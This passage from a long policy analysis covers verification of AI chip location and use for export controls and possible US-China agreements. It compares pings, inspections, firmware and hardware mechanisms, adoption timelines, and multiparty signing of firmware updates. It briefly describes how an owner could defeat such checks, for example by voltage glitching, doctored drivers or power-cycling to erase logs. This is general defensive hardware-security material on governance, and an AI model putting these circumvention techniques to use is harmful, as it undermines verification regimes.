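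A chip also has to be reachable over a network. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, notes that the bill allows on-site audits for air-gapped facilities, which have no outside connection. That exception is sensible for export enforcement, but in an agreement between rivals, the disconnected sites could well be the ones that worry the other side most.

CSET advises BIS to let companies choose their method at first, and to decide after a testing period whether to prescribe one. This resembles the June text, but CSET would accept only methods that meet all four criteria, while the June text would also allow company statements.

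### What each method leaves behind

The CSET simulation measured diverted chips found per dollar, which is the right measure for an agency chasing smugglers. It leaves out whether a method creates equipment or habits that rival states could use later, and the methods differ much more in this than in cost.

| Method | What it can show | What a later agreement could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements and inventories | A company's records account for the chips | The records, if the other side believes them |
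| Video and mail-in inspections | Someone can produce the chips on request | Very little |
| On-site inspections | The chips were there on the day | Trained inspectors and procedures that both sides could adopt |
| GPS and topology-based methods | A position or network that the owner may have faked | Very little |
| Pings | The chip's key answered from within a certain distance | Signed chip identities, software that answers challenges, landmark servers |

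If exporters met the mandate with statements and inventories, a government that wanted technical checks in 2030 would have to start introducing them then. That could still work. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100, and AI Frontiers says existing chips would need only a firmware update. Persuading owners to install it would be harder, because they would have bought their chips with no duty to respond to location checks, and those with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

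On-site inspections leave nothing on the chip either, but they have the advantage of not requiring trust in the chip. Under the IAPS proposal, an inspector checks that the number of servers matches expectations, then examines a few at random. Two states could do this to each other on equal terms. An inspector may also notice a hall full of undeclared machines, whereas a ping reaches only chips that the verifier already knows about. But inspectors need access. A Malaysian data centre may admit American inspectors because it wants to keep buying American chips. China has no comparable leverage over an American cloud company, so its inspectors would need a treaty to get in.

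Checking location by ping leaves more that other states could use for verification. Each covered chip would have an identity that an outside party could challenge, and running the system would show how often compliant chips fail the check and why. If two states later declared their chips to each other, each could challenge a sample to confirm that the declared identities existed and answered from the right region. The method could also expose double counting, because one chip cannot reply within 2 milliseconds to servers in both Beijing and Guangzhou.

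Scher and Thiergart list ping-based tracking as one way to verify an international agreement, though it is relatively imprecise. They add that a strong version of flexHEG, the proposed open and tamper-resistant design, would make location checks unnecessary, because the parties could govern a chip remotely wherever it was. Pings would therefore matter most before such hardware existed.

Another technique might combine the strengths of pings and inspections. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that confirm their neighbours are still beside them, without establishing their absolute position. An inspector could visit once and record which machines stood together. If half the machines in a rack were later removed, the rest would report it. The other side would still have to trust the reporting machines, but it could ask for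 fewer visits and would not need a landmark accurate enough to pick out one building.

### Landmarks on a rival's territory

A precise location check needs a server near the chip, which is awkward when the chip is in a rival's country. To locate a chip in Guizhou to within 200 km, American officials would need a server no more than 200 km from it, almost certainly in a building under Chinese control. The hosts could move the server or open it up, and they might suspect that it was there to map their data centres.

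China would have little reason to accept results from a network run by BIS, or from one run by a BIS-certified third party, which is what CSET recommends for export enforcement. But each state could install its own server at an agreed site, send its own challenges and rely on its own clock, because checking a signature takes only the chip's public key. Both would want seals on their equipment and the right to visit it. Even so, a second set of servers is a modest expense for two governments negotiating over frontier AI.

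A drafter can make that arrangement easy or hard. If the chips' software answers challenges from any server on an approved list, adding a rival's landmarks means changing the list. If it answers only the manufacturer's servers, the rival has to wait for a software update, which the manufacturer may not want to write. A mandate could require support for more than one landmark operator from the start, which would also help BIS if it ever wanted to replace a contractor.

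Even with trusted clocks, a state could still doubt keys that a rival's company had put into the chips. If the company had kept a copy of a key, a machine in Virginia could use it to answer Chinese officials on time while the real chip ran elsewhere.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out requirements for a system that avoids this dependence. The system needs no mutually trusted chips and never relies on hardware signing keys alone to defend against counterfeits. Instead, guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the monitoring devices were installed and wired correctly. Pings could still serve as a cheap cross-check between inspections, but neither side would rely on them as proof.

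### The place of a chip and the identity of its user

Even a location check that works perfectly doesn't show who is using a chip or for what purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this objection in May 2025, soon after Senator Cotton introduced his bill. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping would return the same location in both cases. The CAIS Action Fund presents this limit as an advantage, because buyers can be sure that the software would not expose their models, data or computations.

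The US government has since dealt with remote use in a separate rule, which BIS (2026) issued in November to stop customers from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

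"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the original export. Operators that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

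Pings can't enforce any of this. Compliance depends on contracts, customer checks and company ownership records, and a shell company can hide a Chinese parent from a cloud provider much as it can from a server dealer. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia has said it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide. Nvidia too will have to find out who the customers are.

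The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. This widens the gap between export law and the June test, which would miss an unlicensed shipment to any of the five countries unless the Secretary had named that country a destination of concern.

The objection is weaker than it looks as an argument against using pings to catch smugglers. A Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia depends on an operator that BIS can investigate and cut off from future supplies, while one with smuggled chips in its own building does not. Location checks make smuggling riskier, and pushing developers towards rented chips has some value if BIS can police the rentals.

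The objection is much more serious for an agreement between the United States and China, since most of the relevant chips would be where their owners said they were. The idea of linked data centres would be useful, since a developer could split a forbidden run between sites. But BIS measures the capacity a customer can reach, while a limit on training would apply to the computation performed. A customer that used 700 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold, yet could do four times as much computation as one that used 2,000 for a month.

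## Driver, firmware or silicon: where to put the mechanism and how long each takes

A chip can answer a ping with a key it already holds. Measuring how much computation 700 chips perform in a year is harder, because it requires a component that can observe the work and that the chips' owner can't interfere with. Either mechanism could go in the host computer's software, the chip's firmware, a separate security module beside the chip, or the chip's silicon. American drafters have left the choice open. The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, accepts any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism", as well as physical security.

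*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of these places and is the main source for the table.

| Place | What it can observe | Who can alter it | Can existing chips get it? | Assurance against a state that owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or host software | Code and data that the host sends to the chip | The owner | Yes, by download | Low |
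| Chip firmware | Potentially everything inside the chip | Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key | Yes, if the chip has a suitable processor | Low to moderate, since outsiders can't easily check a proprietary chip |
| Separate module | Network traffic, power use and sometimes the chip's memory | Whoever holds the module's signing keys, though the owner may try to bypass it | Yes, with physical access | Moderate to high, if both sides can inspect it and a sealed enclosure protects it |
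| The chip's silicon | Whatever the designers connect it to | Nobody after manufacture, except for parts that run firmware | No | Potentially the highest, if the other side can rule out a backdoor |

The last column assumes a state that has signed an agreement and cheats in secret. Petrie and Aarne think such a state could assign hundreds of specialists to the job, and it would have free access to its own chips. To hide a large training run, it would have to defeat the mechanism on thousands of them, so it matters how well an attack scales. Copying a doctored driver to 50,000 machines, once it has been written, takes almost no effort, while opening 50,000 sealed enclosures without leaving a mark is much harder.

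### Software and firmware

Host software is the quickest place to start and the easiest to cheat. The driver passes instructions to the chip, so software at that level can log the code and data. In April 2025 two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on such logs. In EQTY Lab's design, keys inside the central processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads, along with a temporary key that signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full log can check that a developer trained a model as claimed.

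But the developer can run different software, and the log will not cover those hours. Petrie and Aarne think this approach may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. Between states, they would use it as a stopgap, preferably backed by seals, extra sensors and intelligence work.

Firmware is harder to replace than a driver because the chip checks its signature. It may also have access to more of the chip than a drafter would expect. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small programmable processors, some of which serve as a system processor with full access to the GPU, including the circuits that control its memory. A firmware update could therefore add a fairly capable monitor to some existing chips, but only with substantial help from the company that designed them.

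An owner with physical access can still attack the signature check. In a voltage glitch, the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected device, the check may wrongly pass. Designers can defend against this by repeating the important steps and comparing the results, but this doesn't help a rival that distrusts the manufacturer.

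### Security hardware already on the chips

AI chips already have some of the parts a stronger mechanism would need, because cloud customers want them. Secure boot restricts a chip to firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Many devices add rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a number in secure memory and refuses older versions. Without it, an owner could reinstall a signed version with a known flaw. The H100 also has its own private key for signing attestations.

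Nvidia's confidential computing builds on these parts. It runs a customer's work in a protected environment and attests to how that environment is configured. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described it as an early-access product that worked within one server but not across several. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, far more than one server holds. Nvidia did not claim that the product would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

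Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that the H100's private key was safe from the most capable states. They had seen no sign that existing chips had been tested extremely rigorously, and concluded with low confidence that the chips were probably insecure.

These features also protect the wrong party for mutual verification. Cloud customers pay for protection against the operator or an outside hacker, but under an agreement on AI, the mechanism has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, and few owners will pay extra for that.

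Two open projects could help with the trust problem. Caliptra is a root of trust for data-centre chips, and OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust in silicon. Petrie and Aarne list both as possible starting points for a small, auditable security processor. The company zeroRISC has worked on a version of OpenTitan's secure boot that would resist attack by quantum computers.

An open root of trust would still leave most of an AI chip closed to inspection. Scher and Thiergart see little precedent for a high-performance processor that rival states both trust, and they note that open designs such as OpenTitan are far slower than leading AI chips. But a security processor can be slow because it only has to check the work, which is a good reason to keep it separate from the main chip's circuits, either as its own block on the same silicon or in a module beside it.

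### Adding a module to chips in use

A separate module can be added to chips that are already in data centres, and the chip's designer doesn't have to make it. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, the component through which a chip exchanges data with machines elsewhere in the data centre. That traffic passes through it, and it can also read the chip's memory. Amazon already fits its own controllers in place of Nvidia's in some Nvidia racks.

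The server's management module is easier to replace and matters less to performance. It can access information such as power use, but it is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

For rival states, the great advantage is that one module could work with chips from different makers. The two sides could develop it together and fit it to Nvidia chips in Virginia and Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. They could also build in three processors from different manufacturers, run the same check on all three and accept the majority's answer. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to falsify the result.

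But retrofitting requires inspectors to find the chips and get access to them, and Scher and Thiergart consider it less reliable than fitting a mechanism during production. They would rely on owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Once the module is installed, the owner may try to disconnect it or give it false data. Nvidia's privacy protections can also interfere. The 2025 version of its confidential computing blocked outside devices from reading the chip's memory directly.

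A sealed enclosure around the chip and module would make tampering harder, but data centres need constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Each repair could give an owner an excuse to open a seal. The parties would need rules on who may carry out repairs and who has to watch.

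Heat is another difficulty. Companies have sold tamper-resistant enclosures for cryptographic processors for decades, but AI chips give off far more heat than those processors do. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an effort to build a prototype of the flexHEG design from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, with most of the money going to the AI processor. They did not intend the prototype to meet all the security requirements, so its price is only weak evidence of what a secure version would cost.

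### From specification to shipped chips

New silicon has to go through more stages than software does. Somebody first has to specify what the circuit must measure and which attacks it must withstand. Engineers then design it, a factory makes test chips, and specialists try to break them. If they succeed, the engineers have to repeat part of the process. The manufacturer can put the circuit into its products and begin replacing the chips already in use only after the test chips withstand these attacks.

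The design work is fairly modest. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years for a trustworthy open-source processor block, which a team of 20 might complete in six months to two years. Fitting such hardware into every leading AI chip takes longer, because each manufacturer works to its own multi-year schedule.

| Mechanism | Estimated time | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location tracking (Scher and Thiergart) | 2–4 years | States may attack it, but it needs no new hardware |
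| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | 1–3 years | Somebody can find the chips and reach them |
| New chips with stronger security (Scher and Thiergart) | 2–5 years | Includes replacing most of the existing stock |
| FlexHEG by firmware update or retrofit (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years | Integration turns out to be straightforward |
| FlexHEG built into new chips (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years | Manufacturers take an active part and computing capacity keeps growing |

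The estimate for ping-based tracking is much longer than the roughly one year Avellar and Grunewald allow for location checks, probably because a check that has to withstand a state's attempts to defeat it needs extra testing.

For new chips, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. They call this estimate rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. Some of their sources put a major change at three years. They add another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation's launch for older chips to stop being useful in frontier development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the whole process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The 2030 date assumes a one-year design phase, which looks very optimistic for the industry as a whole.

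Scher and Thiergart's range is shorter mainly because they expect new chips to make up most of the stock sooner. They say only that the shift would take more than a year.

### How quickly new chips dominate the stock

A simple calculation helps to choose between these estimates. Suppose that every new chip has the required feature, that nobody retires an old one, and that total computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the share of capacity with the feature is:

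coverage = 1 − 1/*g*^*t*

If capacity doubles every year, the feature covers 50% after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

Capacity has recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capacity tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent in speed to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer figure, from November 2026, of 2.6-fold growth in a year.

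Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth in sales is consistent with the growth in total stock. If capacity tripled in 2025, about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add 33.3 million and bring the total to about 53 million, or 2.7 times the 2025 total.

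| Yearly growth in capacity | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% | 5.7 years |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 3.3 years |
| 2.6 times (November 2026 figure) | 62% | 85% | 94% | 2.4 years |
| 3 times (2025 figure) | 67% | 89% | 96% | 2.1 years |

The top row covers the possibility that growth slows. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. If companies bought fewer new chips, the old ones without the feature would matter for longer.

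The calculation also overestimates how quickly new chips spread at first, since manufacturers keep selling old models for a while. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's change from the A100 to the H100, the H100 supplied 8% of the two chips' combined new computing power in the third quarter of 2022, 42% in the next quarter and 92% a year after the first sales, counting the export versions of both. That was during an exceptional surge in demand. Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds that new flagship chips make up most of Nvidia's installed computing power within three years, whereas the formula would predict one year.

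A recent changeover also looks fast. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. Adding up to a year to the 2.4 years in the table therefore seems reasonable. The resulting range of 2.4 to 3.4 years falls mostly within Petrie and Aarne's 2.7 to 3.9 years, and Scher and Thiergart's two-year minimum for design and replacement together looks hard to achieve by comparison.

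Even a small uncovered share can be a large amount of computing power. If the first chips with the feature arrived at the end of 2028 and total AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips without the feature would by then amount to about 360 million H100-equivalents. Three years later they would be only 6% of the total, but that would still be nearly seven times all the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2026.

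Whether this leftover capacity matters depends on the agreement. If the parties care only about the most advanced systems, old chips matter less over time. If they want to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, old chips remain dangerous because training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Under an agreement with a fixed limit, the parties would therefore have to retrofit the old chips, inspect them or agree to retire them.

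The calculation also assumes that chips everywhere have the feature. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If manufacturers put the feature only into chips for export, and that share stayed the same, the feature would cover at most 28% of new capacity. After three years in which total capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would cover at most 26% of the total.

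One argument for putting the mechanism in silicon is that a company can easily send software only to foreign customers, but has less reason to design a separate chip for them. A circuit built for an export rule would probably end up in chips sold to American data centres too, even if the manufacturer left it switched off there until Congress extended the mandate.

### Whether to start with software

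It is sensible for the first mandate to use software or firmware, because a location check doesn't need new circuits and engineers can correct mistakes quickly. This approach also leaves time to learn what an agreement would have to measure. A circuit designed in 2027 around current training methods might measure the wrong thing by 2032.

Petrie and Aarne think that progress on automatic checks in software would probably transfer to dedicated hardware if the hardware had access to the same information. The 2025 Senate bill had a similar sequence. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would have started with location checks and then phased in stronger secondary protections.

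The second phase may never come. If Commerce accepts a firmware ping as full compliance, chip designers have no regulatory reason to set aside silicon for anything stronger. They might set some aside anyway, because AI companies want to protect their model weights from theft. But protecting weights doesn't require a circuit that can prove to a foreign government how the buyer used the chip.

Under the June text, the first requirement for an improved mechanism might not come until the end of 2030. If designers waited until then to start work, one to four years of design and another 2.4 years of sales would bring coverage to 90% between mid-2034 and mid-2037. If they started at the beginning of 2027, coverage would reach 90% between mid-2030 and mid-2033. The late start would miss 2032, by which time the leverage behind a mandate is eroding in Ansari's pessimistic scenario.

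The cost of reserving some silicon looks bearable by comparison. Petrie and Aarne would like a security processor powerful enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or roughly 0.5% of the chip's computing power. They informally guess that buyers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulation required it.

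Commerce could therefore accept firmware for location checks while telling designers what it may want from later chips. The June text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks, and it would not prevent such an announcement. The published amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) also requires Commerce to consult hardware-security experts, companies in the chip supply chain and academic researchers. Designers could use this consultation to say what they can reserve cheaply, such as spare capacity on a programmable processor or secure storage for additional keys.

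Foreign buyers may suspect that a security processor left dormant for later use is a backdoor, and a rival state certainly would. Designers could reduce that suspicion by publishing the processor's design before shipping it, even if nobody has yet decided what it will do.

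## Firmware updates: who may change the mechanism later

Publishing a processor's design lets outsiders examine what it can do when it ships. But its later behavior depends on its firmware, which the holder of the signing key can replace without touching the hardware.

### How a chip accepts new code

With an open root of trust such as Caliptra, anyone can read how the chip handles an update. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, gives a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

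1. The manufacturer gives the new firmware a version number, signs it and sends it out with the matching public keys.
2. The chip starts from read-only code, which is part of the silicon and which no update can change. This code computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the public keys and compares it with a hash in the chip's fuses. A fuse is a one-time switch, which nobody can restore once somebody has burned it.
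3. The read-only code checks other fuses to see whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the key.
4. It checks the signature, which covers a list of hashes, and compares each piece of firmware with its entry on the list.
5. It compares the version number with a counter, also in fuses. If the number is lower than the counter, the chip rejects the firmware even though the signature is valid.
6. The new firmware runs.

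Nvidia's recent chips start in much the same way. In the H100's generation and the one after it, a security processor starts from read-only code, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The processor checks the signature on a first piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the next.

The version counter provides the chip's rollback protection. It can only go up, as NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* specifies for some of the company's automotive chips, and it can run out. Caliptra's counter must allow at least 64 steps. A manufacturer that used one a month would use up 64 in a little over five years, so under the specification manufacturers are expected to use the feature sparingly.

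Permission to raise the counter is dangerous because an attacker could run it up to the maximum, and the chip would then reject all existing firmware. This would work as a kill switch until the manufacturer signed a release with a high enough number. Nvidia's automotive chips can guard against this by locking the fuses before the operating system starts.

### Repair and intrusion by the same route

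A mechanism that nobody can update will keep the flaws it shipped with and can't gain functions developed later. Ansari places on-chip metering and proof-of-training protocols, two of the functions a treaty would most need, at the research stage, so chips sold in 2028 could probably gain them only through an update. An early flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), therefore treats the ability of decision-makers to change the rules without new hardware as essential.

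The same route can deliver functions that nobody agreed to. Suppose Chinese engineers spend March inspecting firmware version 12, which only answers location challenges. In April, the US government orders Nvidia to sign version 13, which also records what the chip computes, or stops the chip when a certain message arrives. Version 13 passes every check in the sequence, because a signature shows who released the code, not what it does. Someone who stole the signing key could also get such an update accepted. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security modules in cars, warns that an attacker with a compromised key can install malicious but validly signed firmware across a whole fleet.

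The version counter makes this worse, because if version 13 raises it, the data centre can't go back to the version its engineers inspected. Owners of AI chips already face similar restrictions. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its confidential-computing features that once a Hopper system has firmware 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia doesn't support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Nvidia presumably had an ordinary engineering reason, but a suspicious government would have to take that on trust.

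Attestation gives some warning, since the chip signs fingerprints of the firmware it is running. Caliptra also keeps a cumulative record of its firmware since power-on, which later versions cannot erase, so a verifier could tell if a chip had run a bad version B between versions A and C. But the record resets after a full power-down, so an owner could run version B for a week, switch the chip off and on again, and present a clean history. Petrie and Aarne would give flexHEG's security processor enough permanent memory for months of logs, which would make this much harder.

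### Fixed code and the owner's consent

If the whole mechanism were read-only, an inspection of the design would remain valid for the chip's lifetime, but mistakes in the design could never be fixed. A state that found a flaw could exploit it on thousands of chips until they wore out.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept that Petrie and colleagues credit to him, David Dalrymple (2025) is more hopeful about getting code right the first time. He cites HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs. He expects the necessary mathematical proofs to take much less work with AI. This strengthens the case for a small fixed core more than the case for fixing the rest of the mechanism, because a proof shows only that code meets its specification, and negotiators in 2032 may want a different one.

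A less drastic remedy lets the owner refuse an update. Caliptra requires the owner's signature on firmware as well as the manufacturer's, and fuses can tie a chip to one owner's key. Other industries have similar schemes. In an example from *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021), a solar-power site needs to repair an inverter's firmware. The manufacturer's quality department, the site's operations team and the site's owner must all sign the command before the equipment acts on it.

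Requiring the owner's consent would protect a data centre in Shanghai from version 13, but it would leave the other party to an agreement unprotected. If American inspectors found a flaw that let Chinese-owned chips under-report their training, the owner would have good reason to refuse the fix.

Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if the mechanism only produces attestations, because each attestation shows which set of rules it covers and the verifier can reject outdated ones. Voluntary updates aren't enough if the mechanism enforces rules, because an owner could escape a new rule by never installing the update. For that case, they propose a licence that expires. The chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence, and each licence specifies the lowest firmware version allowed. This gives the chip a shutdown function, which a first mandate that requires only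 evidence of location doesn't need.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

An owner's consent means little if the owner can't tell what the update does. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source code gets the same file, bit for bit, as the one the manufacturer signed. If the manufacturer lets experts see the source code, they can then read it and know that it matches what the chip runs. Caliptra's firmware format helps by including an identifier for the exact version of the source. Nvidia's customers have less information. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asked whether there was any way to reproduce the measurements independently, without querying the GPU. The reply listed what the GPU measures and signs but offered no method for rebuilding it.

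Reproducible builds don't expose a release that the manufacturer keeps secret. Nvidia could publish a harmless version 13 and send a doctored one to a single data centre. A public log deals with this by listing the hash of every release. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes systems in which independent monitors fetch new entries, check that the log is consistent and flag anything suspicious. If chips run only logged firmware, Nvidia would have to list the doctored version in the public log before a chip would run it.

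A log by itself may reveal an abuse only after the damage is done, and a dishonest operator could show different lists to different people. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a stricter technique, witness cosigning, in which the recipient accepts a signed statement only if many independent servers have signed it too. A thief who has the manufacturer's key therefore can't use it in secret. These witnesses only confirm that they have seen a release and don't have to approve of it, so they are easier to recruit than states that would share control over the code.

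Logs could begin with chips already in use, because a data centre's staff can check a release against the log before installing it. That protects an honest owner against the manufacturer. If the owner is cheating, perhaps with the manufacturer's help, the verifier has to compare the fingerprints in the chip's attestations with the log. Proving that no secret release exists is hard. Petrie and Aarne think that showing a party had not signed something would probably take evidence from every device that holds the party's signing key.

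### Limits that no update can lift

Dalrymple sets a stricter standard than any of these. A flexHEG must not become a tool for covert surveillance, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". A software safeguard can't meet this requirement, because an update could remove it. He concludes that the core functions must work on a machine with no outside connection, or on one connected through a data diode, which physically limits data to one direction. The chip could establish its location from signed signals that satellites broadcast continuously, received through an antenna and the diode. This would give spying firmware no new channel for sending out what it collected.

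Ping-based location verification fails this test because a ping requires a reply. Any attestation that a chip sends over the network automatically also fails. An owner could still read an attestation and deliver it by hand, which would let the owner decide whether to release it.

Dalrymple treats shutdown differently from surveillance. He wants the governing authority to be able to block certain computations whatever the owner does, but only under policies that the owner can see. A quorum would approve changes to the policies and could change its own membership, so control could begin with one government and later pass to several without new chips. He suggests the policies might change as often as every 10 minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. At that rate, a 64-step fuse counter would be used up in under 11 hours, so the policies would need another defence against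 rollback, such as a time stamp and a short lifetime.

He also wants some updates to permanently limit what later ones can do, so that states can bind themselves never to use the mechanism for certain purposes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are less confident. It is hard to turn a principle such as "no future rule may disadvantage a particular state" into something a chip can test. They find it more feasible to allow only changes that make the rules more permissive, which could be as simple as letting owners skip any update they dislike. But then the parties couldn't tighten the rules in response to evidence of a new danger, and owners could leave security flaws in place. An inspector can confirm that a chip has no outward connection far more easily than confirm a restriction on code that nobody has written yet,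 so a drafter would do better to rely on physical limits where possible.

### Signatures from several parties

Physical limits guard only against the abuses that designers foresaw. To guard against others, rival states could share control over each firmware release. Petrie and Aarne set out a short program for "k-of-n" approval, in which a chip accepts an update once *k* of the *n* parties on its list have signed it. The chip computes the firmware's hash and checks the signatures one by one, skipping any from parties that are not on the list or have already been counted, until it finds *k* valid ones.

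The obvious rule for two states is to require both to sign every firmware update. Neither state can then secretly change the firmware, but neither can repair it alone. If researchers publish a serious flaw and one state withholds its signature, every chip stays vulnerable. That state might be holding out for a concession, or it might be exploiting the flaw. If either state lost its signing key, the firmware could never be updated again.

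Adding a neutral member changes the arithmetic. Suppose each state has two seats and the neutral member has one.

| Rule | One state alone | One state and the neutral member | Both states | Keys the group can lose and still issue updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-of-two | Cannot act | No neutral member | Can act | 0 |
| Three-of-five | Cannot act | Can act | Can act | 2 |
| Four-of-five | Cannot act | Cannot act | Can act | 1 |

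A three-of-five approval rule makes urgent repairs possible, because the state that wants one has to persuade only the neutral member. But either state could also add a surveillance function over the other's objections if the neutral member agreed. Both states' intelligence services would therefore have a strong motive to bribe or hack the neutral member.

A four-of-five rule restores each state's veto, because a state and the neutral member have only three signatures between them and need one from the other state. If each state's two signers always act together, the rule produces the same decisions as two-of-two, and the neutral member can't break a deadlock over a repair. Its advantage over two-of-two is that losing one key doesn't freeze the firmware. However, one stolen key or disloyal signer from a state would be enough for the other state and the neutral member to override its veto.

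If an update needs approval from *k* of *n* seats, a state can block it by holding at least *n* − *k* + 1 seats. That is two seats if four of five must approve, and three if only three must. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without one, other states could, for example, approve rules that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

Different thresholds for different changes might ease the deadlock. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. This helps less with repairs, because a repair is new code and a chip cannot distinguish it from a backdoor with the same label. An emergency rule would be safer if it could only switch things off. For instance, three of the five members might be able to suspend attestations from a flawed version, while replacement code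 would still need approval from four. One state and the neutral member could then interrupt verification, which the other state would notice, but they couldn't use the emergency rule to spy.

Expiry dates make a veto much more powerful. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement for enforcing rules, every approver must sign each release, and the chip locks when the release expires after a limited time, such as three months. One state could therefore stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, so the arrangement lets a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current release. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly approve stricter firmware and secretly keep extending the old version in its own data centres. Signing hardware that numbers everything it signs might prevent this, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

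The cryptography for joint control of firmware updates is more mature than the politics. *Protecting the Integrity of IoT Sensor Data and Firmware* (2022) describes a consortium that approves firmware for networked meters. The manufacturer posts the hash of a new release and waits through a cooling-off period, and the system includes a veto function. Other members then produce a threshold signature, a single signature that a set number of them must help create. When the membership changes, a chain of signed keys lets the meter move from the old group's key to the new one. The meter therefore stores only one group key, however many members there are, and the group can change without new hardware.

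### What the silicon has to settle

The read-only code has to enforce any requirement for joint signatures, because a later update could remove the requirement from the firmware. The cheapest precaution is to leave room for a second signing key. The chip would need fuses to store the key's hash, and read-only code that requires a matching signature once the hash is written. CHIPS Alliance sets aside 384 bits for such a hash in Caliptra, and expects the entire root of trust to take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip. The fuses could stay blank under a first mandate and later store the hash of a single group key, whether the group has two states or twenty.

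Caliptra's slot for an owner's key could hold a group key, but a cloud company may already be using it, so designers should leave a separate slot for the group key. Caliptra also has space for four conventional manufacturer's keys in case one is stolen, but these can't replace a group key. Firmware can be signed with any of them that the manufacturer hasn't revoked, so if the manufacturer gave them to different governments, each could approve updates alone.

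An empty space is also a risk, because whoever fills it first can veto the chip's updates. The read-only code should control who may fill it, and attestations should show whether it is empty and, if not, which key it holds. Caliptra already reports the owner's key in this way.

Some other features also have to be right before manufacture:

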